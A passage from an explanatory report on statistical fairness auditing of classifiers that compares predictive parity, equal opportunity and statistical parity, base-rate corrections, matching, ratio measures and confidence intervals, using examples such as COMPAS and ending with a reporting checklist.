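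Some auditors set a minimum number of cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), for example, reports error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. With 30 positives per group, an auditor would have about a 73% chance of detecting the insurer's gap of 0.30, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a gap between TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70. A group that meets the minimum may also provide less evidence than its case count suggests, because one patient can account for several cases. In one of that study's comparisons, the 43 hospital readmissions in one racial group came from only 38 patients, and the 31 in another came from only 24.

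Many datasets would not reach 30. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a sample of 511 patients, the recommended minimum under a standard calculation for developing a model of kidney injury. The sample would contain about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. If a fifth of each group had the outcome, there would be about eight positives among the Black patients and three among the Asian patients.

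### Stability and sensitivity

The TPR gap is noisy, but this difference is still easier to detect with it than with the accuracy or flag-rate gap. With 1,000 customers per group, the true TPR gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and the other two gaps are each about 0.2. To detect either of those two with 80% power, the auditor would need at least 160,000 customers per group, about 45 times as many as for the TPR gap.

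The table compares the insurer's classifier with one that has a TPR of 0.8 in both groups. It shows how often each would exceed the tolerance of 0.05, at the same FPR of 0.10 and base rate of 1%:

| Measure | People per group | TPR 0.8 in both groups | TPR 0.8 in A, 0.5 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1,000 | 78% | 93% |
| Equal opportunity | 100,000 | 0.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Accuracy equality | 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
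| Accuracy equality | 100,000 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |
| Statistical parity | 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Statistical parity | 100,000 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

With 1,000 people per group, equal opportunity is a poor test because both classifiers usually fail it. With 100,000, it separates them almost perfectly. Both classifiers pass accuracy equality and statistical parity at either size, and more data would not change that, because the true gap of 0.003 is well within the tolerance. These measures are stable, but here they are almost insensitive to the difference between the groups. In the extreme case, a classifier that never flags anyone has a gap of zero on both measures when base rates are equal.

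Brzezinski and colleagues propose eight properties, but none covers how much a measure changes when a classifier starts to treat one group worse, which is what an auditor most needs to know. However, they present their advice as a matter of statistical suitability, and say that legal, social and cultural considerations should also influence the choice.

Roy and colleagues instead start from the harm that each kind of error does. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need extra support after discharge, they prioritize equal FNRs, because a missed patient goes home without help. For sepsis alerts, they compare the shares of cases missed at a fixed alarm rate, since each hour of delay in treatment lowers the chance of survival. This seems a better starting point. If missed positives do the most harm, an auditor with too few positives should report the TPR gap with its wide interval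 and collect more cases, rather than switch to a measure that barely depends on the positives.

Statistical parity can also be unreliable in small groups. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of people overall get a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before having no positive predictions is significant evidence of a disparity. Simple formulas can understate this uncertainty. For a group of two people in the Adult census data, the usual 95% interval for the statistical parity gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, while a Bayesian interval designed for small samples ran from −0.190 to 0.488.

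### Statistical parity when base rates differ

So far the two groups have had the same base rate. If they do not, statistical parity conflicts with equalized odds (equal TPRs and FPRs). Bargh and colleagues start from the formula for the share of a group that a classifier flags:

share flagged = π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR

If the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

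flag-rate gap = (π(A) − π(B)) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, the classifier is no better than selecting people at random.

They illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer examination. A positive here is someone who will repay on time, which is true of 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers. The table shows four possible classifiers, with the figure for experienced workers first in each cell:

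| Classifier | FPR | TPR | Share preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.43, 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.26 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Only classifier 1 satisfies both equalized odds and statistical parity, and it does no better than a lottery. Classifier 2 satisfies equalized odds but preselects a larger share of experienced workers than of young ones. Classifier 3 achieves statistical parity by preselecting non-repaying young applicants about two and a half times as often as non-repaying experienced ones. Classifier 4 achieves it by failing to preselect 55% of the experienced workers who would repay, compared with 20% of the young ones.

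Even a perfect classifier fails statistical parity when base rates differ, as Grazioso and colleagues note, although it satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and accuracy equality. If the bank in the first example had flagged exactly the borrowers who defaulted, it would have flagged 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

The conflict is smaller when the outcome is rare in both groups, the case for which Brzezinski and colleagues recommend statistical parity. With base rates of 1% and 2%, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.10, the flag rates differ by only 0.007. The classifier can still fail a test based on the ratio of flag rates. If the FPR were 0.01, it would flag 1.8% of one group and 2.6% of the other, a ratio of about 0.69, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

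Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for a difference in base rates before relying on statistical parity. Groups can have equal flag rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. The need for this check reduces the advantage of being able to calculate the flag-rate gap without knowing who was actually positive. To interpret the gap, an auditor needs at least an estimate of each group's base rate, which usually means checking outcomes in a random sample.

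## Ways to keep predictive values and correct for the base rate

An auditor can keep PPV and NPV and try to separate the effect of the base rate from that of the classifier. For some purposes, though, she should not correct for the base rate.

### When the base rate belongs in the answer

Anyone who acts on a flag needs to know how often flags are correct among the people they deal with. Suppose the insurer in Example 1 pays $200 to investigate a flagged claim and recovers $1,000 if the claim is fraudulent. Investigations pay for themselves only if PPV is above 0.20. At a fraud rate of 5%, the PPVs are 0.296 in group A and 0.208 in group B, so investigating flags is worthwhile in both groups. If the fraud rate falls to 1%, the PPVs drop to 0.075 and 0.048, and the insurer loses money on both. A measure that left out the base rate would not change, so the insurer could not use it to detect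 this problem.

When positives are rare, predictive parity can also reveal differences that other measures miss. *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023) tested programs that decide whether two database records refer to the same thing. True matches are rare, so a program that never finds one is still highly accurate. Across several datasets, predictive parity and equal opportunity were the two measures that could reveal unfairness, and the paper recommends both. Brzezinski and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. A PPV gap in such data could still arise partly because matches are more common in one group.

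### Hedden's coins

Equal PPV may be useful to decision makers even if fairness does not require it, as the philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines that everyone gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

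Room A has 12 people with a 0.75 coin and 8 with a 0.125 coin. Room B has 10 people with a 0.6 coin and 10 with a 0.4 coin. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the algorithm's results differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| NPV | 7/8 = 0.875 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| FPR | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
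| FNR | 1/10 = 0.10 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration. Since the algorithm is fair, none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. The algorithm satisfies calibration because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. Hedden also argues for calibration on the grounds that if a score meant different risks in different groups, acting on it would seem to treat people differently because of their group.

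The argument supports requiring each score to mean the same thing in both groups, but not requiring equal PPV. Room A's PPV is higher only because its coins are easier to predict. No correction for the base rate can remove this gap, because the two rooms already have equal base rates and recalculating both PPVs at another shared rate would still leave them unequal.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that most real predictions differ from the coin example. The label on a coin describes that person's own coin, but a score for reoffending or default comes from data about other, similar people. A criterion that is unnecessary for coins may therefore still be necessary for predictions about people. This seems a fair objection to applying the coin argument directly to courts, since a score of 0.6 might be an average over people whose chances are 0.3 and 0.9. But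 it does not establish that fairness requires equal PPV in particular. Hedden also accepts that a violation can be some evidence of unfairness, for example if the algorithm relies on a proxy for group membership. That is enough for an auditor to justify investigating a gap.

Calibration also has critics. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups, and that a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Any imperfect predictor would be uncalibrated for a group defined to contain only the people it got wrong. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race but not by sex, so knowing that a defendant was a Black woman would not settle what her high score meant. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias.

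### Recalculating at one reference base rate

An auditor who wants to compare groups, or years, without the effect of the base rate can choose a reference base rate π₀ and put it into the Bayes' rule formulas for PPV and NPV in place of each group's own π. The results are standardized predictive values. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, call standardized PPV "calibrated precision", though it has nothing to do with calibrated scores. They calculate it directly from the confusion matrix by giving each false positive a weight w:

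PPV at π₀ = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = π(1−π₀) / (π₀(1−π))

For the COMPAS violence score, with a reference base rate of 50%, w is 0.162 for Black defendants and 0.100 for white defendants. The weighted false positives fall from 1,043 to 169 for Black defendants and from 380 to 38 for white defendants. The weighting has about the same effect as randomly deleting non-reoffenders in each group until there are as many of them as reoffenders. Siblini and colleagues got very similar results from the formula and from repeated random deletion on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent.

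The table compares the observed values for the violence score with the values at base rates of 12%, roughly the rate for both groups combined, and 50%. The gap is the Black value minus the white value. All figures come from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV, observed | 0.207 | 0.168 | 0.039 |
| PPV at 12% | 0.181 | 0.216 | −0.036 |
| PPV at 50% | 0.618 | 0.669 | −0.052 |
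| NPV, observed | 0.909 | 0.929 | −0.020 |
| NPV at 12% | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.017 |
| NPV at 50% | 0.617 | 0.566 | 0.052 |

Both gaps change direction at a base rate of 50%. The observed PPV is higher for Black defendants (0.21 against 0.17), but the adjusted PPV is higher for white defendants (0.67 against 0.62). Black defendants reoffended violently at a higher rate, which raised their observed PPV by more than their higher FPR lowered it.

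The reference rate affects the size of a standardized gap but not its direction, because the group with the higher TPR/FPR has the higher PPV at any given base rate. With a tolerance of 0.05, the violence score fails standardized predictive parity at reference rates between about 22% and 53% and passes at all others, so an auditor could change the result by choosing the reference rate after seeing the data.

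Standardizing PPV to a reference base rate of 50% removes much of what makes it useful. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of several hundred datasets. On the four datasets where fewer than 1% of cases were positive, measures standardized to 50% agreed more with the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on TPR and FPR, than with the original PPV-based measures. Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a reference close to the actual base rate, so that false positives keep roughly their real weight.

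The same correction works for measures that include PPV. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses it for the F1 score, which combines PPV and TPR:

F1 at π₀ = 2·TPR / (2·TPR + FPR·(1−π₀)/π₀ + FNR)

### Comparing likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios avoid the choice of a reference because they do not contain the base rate at all. For the violence score they are:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| LR+ = TPR/FPR | 1.62 | 2.03 |
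| LR− = FNR/TNR | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A flag roughly doubled the odds of violent reoffending for a white defendant and raised them by 62% for a Black defendant. The absence of a flag cut the odds by 23% for a white defendant and 38% for a Black defendant. A flag was therefore stronger evidence about white defendants, while the absence of one was stronger evidence about Black defendants.

Dividing LR+ by LR− gives the diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well a test separates positives from negatives overall. It is 2.61 for Black defendants and 2.64 for white defendants, so the score seems to have separated reoffenders from others about equally well in both groups. The likelihood ratios seem to differ mainly because of where the cutoff fell. The cutoff flagged 41% of Black defendants but only 20% of white defendants, so it was in effect stricter for white defendants. A stricter cutoff usually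 makes a flag stronger evidence of reoffending and the absence of a flag weaker evidence against it.

Nobody can act on likelihood ratios without also knowing the base rate. They are also easy to misread, and ProPublica's journalists misread them in their *Technical response to Northpointe*. LR+ is undefined if a classifier makes no false positives, which is likely in small groups.

### What if the error rates would not stay fixed?

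Standardized predictive values describe a hypothetical population with a different base rate but the same TPR and FPR. Likelihood ratios can describe the audited data without assuming that TPR and FPR stay the same when the base rate changes, but applying them to a population with another base rate requires that assumption. Asiaee and Aryan call it group-conditional prior probability shift, and it often failed for arrests and even for some medical models.

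When the assumption holds, it is very useful, because an auditor can estimate current predictive values without any new outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan show that old error rates and new predictions are enough. Solving the formula for the share of people flagged for π gives

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a classifier had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.10 last year and flags 13.5% of people this year. Assuming those rates have not changed, the estimated base rate is now 5% and the estimated PPV is 0.30. But if the FPR has risen to 0.12 without anyone noticing, the true base rate is about 2.2% and the PPV is 0.13, less than half the estimate.

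The assumption can also fail when an auditor compares two groups at one time. Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, 0.2 and 0.6, and the classifier flags everyone who scores 0.6. Half of group A scores 0.6, but only a quarter of group B does. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 300, 200, 100, 400 | 150, 100, 150, 600 |
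| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| NPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LR+ | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| LR− | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| PPV at 50% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| NPV at 50% | 0.73 | 0.63 |

A flag means a 60% risk for everyone, and both predictive parities hold exactly. Standardizing creates a PPV gap of 0.09 and an NPV gap of 0.10. The groups differ because B has fewer high-risk people. If more of B's members became high-risk, its base rate, TPR and FPR would all rise, but its PPV would stay at 0.60. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* explains that when a score is calibrated across two groups, gaps in such measures come directly from differences in how risk is distributed.

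With the COMPAS violence score, the group with the lower base rate also has fewer flags, a higher LR+ and a higher LR−. The reversal at 50% could therefore come from different mixes of risk, from a score that means different things in the two groups, or from both, so it is not evidence that Black defendants were flagged less carefully. Comparing the groups' reoffending rates at each score would help distinguish these explanations, which no choice of reference rate can do.

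Standardizing is therefore easier to defend for disease than for reoffending, and only if someone has recently checked the error rates.

### Comparing matched populations

If the problem arises because the groups contain different mixes of people, an auditor could compare only similar people. Beigang proposes doing this in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023) with matching, which researchers use to compare treated and untreated patients outside a randomized trial. The auditor builds a dataset in which both groups have the same mix of relevant characteristics, then tests equalized odds and predictive parity on it. In the thesis *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang argues that the two criteria no longer conflict when modified in this way.

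For a profile x, such as men under 25 with one prior conviction, let q(x) be its share of the matched data. Let f(x) be the share of a group's members with that profile whom the classifier flags, and r(x) the share of those flagged who are positive. The group's matched PPV is then

Σ q(x)·f(x)·r(x) / Σ q(x)·f(x)

with the same q(x) for both groups. If people with the same profile have the same risk and the classifier treats them alike, f(x) and r(x) are also the same, so the PPVs are equal. The base rates are equal too, which is why the conflict with equalized odds disappears. In practice this depends on the auditor having recorded every characteristic that matters.

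Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried matching on COMPAS records from Broward County. They matched Black and white defendants by sex, age and prior convictions, and in two of the datasets by charge as well. The table shows the size of the PPV gap and the TPR and FPR gaps added together:

| Data | PPV gap | TPR gap + FPR gap |
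|---|---|---|
| All charges, unmatched | 0.051 | 0.423 |
| All charges, exact matches | 0.026 | 0.140 |
| All charges, matches within broad categories | 0.072 | 0.295 |
| Battery, unmatched | 0.082 | 0.358 |
| Battery, matched by adding records | 0.080 | 0.287 |
| Battery, matched by deleting records | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| Theft, unmatched | 0.035 | 0.296 |
| Theft, matched by adding records | 0.040 | 0.171 |

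Matching reduced the error-rate gaps in every comparison, but it reduced the PPV gap in three and increased it in two. With all charges included, the PPV gap halved or grew by 43%, depending on how closely the researchers matched people. Black defendants still had a higher FPR in every dataset after matching, which makes it harder to attribute that gap entirely to differences in age, sex and criminal history.

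Matching also changes which people the audit describes. About 51% of the original defendants had more than one prior conviction, but only 20% of those in the exactly matched data did. The share of people over 45 fell from 22% to 8%. Some records appeared up to seven times, so the 2,000 matched records contain less information than records from 2,000 different people would. Honenberger and colleagues conclude that matching is promising but can introduce biases.

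Another problem is deciding what to match on. If police record more minor offenses in one group, its members get higher scores and more flags. Matching on criminal record removes those extra flags from the comparison by comparing only people with equally long records. This is right for testing whether the classifier treats equal records equally, but not for measuring how many people it wrongly flags.

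### Ratios and complements

None of these corrections changes the fact that a difference between two NPVs must be small when positives are rare. Ratios can help, if the auditor applies them to the right quantity. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, define the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller value divided by the larger, and show that

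ratio gap = difference / larger value

The larger value is at most 1, so the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. A classifier with a ratio gap below 0.05 therefore has a difference below 0.05, but the reverse need not be true. With FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is 0.01, but one group is falsely flagged at twice the rate of the other. Yeh and colleagues recommend using ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, and ideally using both. They also spoke to five teams that had used differences in published research, and all five had done so only because earlier papers did.

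Their experiments covered FPR, FNR and accuracy, not predictive values. For NPV, the formula explains why the bank's classifier passed a ratio test on NPV but failed it on 1 − NPV: dividing by a number close to 1 changes little, while dividing by a small one changes a lot. The COMPAS violence score shows the same contrast:

| | Black | White | Difference | Smaller / larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
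| NPV | 0.909 | 0.929 | 0.020 | 0.98 |
| 1 − NPV | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.78 |
| PPV | 0.207 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.81 |
| 1 − PPV | 0.793 | 0.832 | 0.039 | 0.95 |

Under the four-fifths rule, the violence score easily passes on NPV but fails on 1−NPV, although both describe the same defendants. An auditor should compare each predictive value with its complement and report the ratio for the smaller one, here 1−NPV and PPV, because a relative difference is visible there.

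Ratios do not remove differences in base rates between groups. Among unflagged defendants, the odds of violent reoffending were 1.31 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. That figure is the base-rate odds ratio, 1.62, multiplied by the ratio of the groups' LR− values, 0.81, so the score reduced the disparity that the base rates alone would have produced. Ratios are also unstable when counts are very small. If one unflagged person in 1,000 is positive in one group and two in 1,000 are positive in the other, a difference of one person produces a ratio of 0.5.

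### Confidence intervals

An interval shows whether the data can support any of these comparisons. For large samples, the standard error of a PPV gap is

√(PPV(A)·(1−PPV(A))/flagged(A) + PPV(B)·(1−PPV(B))/flagged(B))

For NPV, the auditor uses the number of unflagged people instead. For the ratio of two LR+ values, she can calculate an interval on the logarithmic scale. Each group contributes a variance of 1/TP − 1/(TP+FN) + 1/FP − 1/(FP+TN). These methods give the following results for the violence score:

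| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPV gap, Black − white | 0.039 | −0.002 to 0.080 |
| NPV gap, Black − white | −0.020 | −0.038 to −0.002 |
| PPV gap at 50%, Black − white | −0.052 | −0.100 to −0.003 |
| LR+, white / Black | 1.25 | 1.01 to 1.56 |
| 1 − NPV, white / Black | 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.97 |

The observed PPV gap is compatible both with no true difference and with one that exceeds the 0.05 tolerance. The NPV gap is probably not zero, but its whole interval lies within the tolerance. The reversal after standardizing is less certain than it appears from the figures 0.62 and 0.67, since its interval almost reaches zero. Whether the complement fails the four-fifths rule is also uncertain, because the interval includes ratios well above 0.80.

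These formulas work poorly with only a few flags or misses, for which exact methods are better. More labeled outcomes would narrow the intervals, but they can be expensive. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that a doctor may need 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image. Their method combines a small labeled sample with a large number of cases that have predictions but no known outcomes:

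1. In each group, fit a regression on the labeled cases to predict the outcome from the classifier's score, its yes-or-no prediction and other available information, such as age.
2. Use the regression to estimate each unlabeled person's chance of being positive.
3. Average these chances over the flagged people to estimate PPV. Average them over the unflagged people and subtract the result from 1 to estimate NPV.

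Even if the regression has the wrong form, the estimates approach the true values as the labeled sample grows, because including the yes-or-no prediction makes the regression's average match the actual share of positives among both flagged and unflagged labeled cases. In two audits, one of health records and one of medical images, the method roughly halved the variance compared with using labeled cases alone. That would shrink an interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points to about 5, the same improvement as doubling the number of labels.

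The method requires the labeled cases to be a random sample of the population. Past welfare investigations would not qualify, because caseworkers or a model chose them. Random sampling also gives little information about PPV when flags are rare. Sweden's model flagged about 0.5% of applicants, so a random sample of 1,047 people would include only about five flagged applicants, too few for a reliable regression. The method makes estimates more precise but does not correct for the base rate.

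### A reporting checklist

An audit that uses predictive values should include the following:

1. The confusion matrix and base rate for each group, with an explanation of how the auditor learned the outcomes and whether the labeled cases were a random sample.
2. PPV and NPV at the actual base rates, with intervals for the gaps. If nobody was flagged, report PPV as undefined.
3. The largest gap that a classifier no worse than chance could have. For NPV this is the larger base rate, and for PPV it is 1 minus the smaller one. If the limit is below the tolerance, a pass means very little.
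4. TPR, FPR and both likelihood ratios, with intervals, so that readers can recalculate PPV and NPV for their own population.
5. Differences and ratios, with each ratio taken on the smaller of the predictive value and its complement.
6. Outcome rates at each score or risk level, by group and, where numbers allow, by combinations such as race and sex.
7. For standardized values, a reference rate chosen in advance and close to the actual ones, and any evidence that error rates would stay the same at that rate.
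8. For matched data, the variables used, the reasons for choosing them, and how the matched people differ from everyone else.
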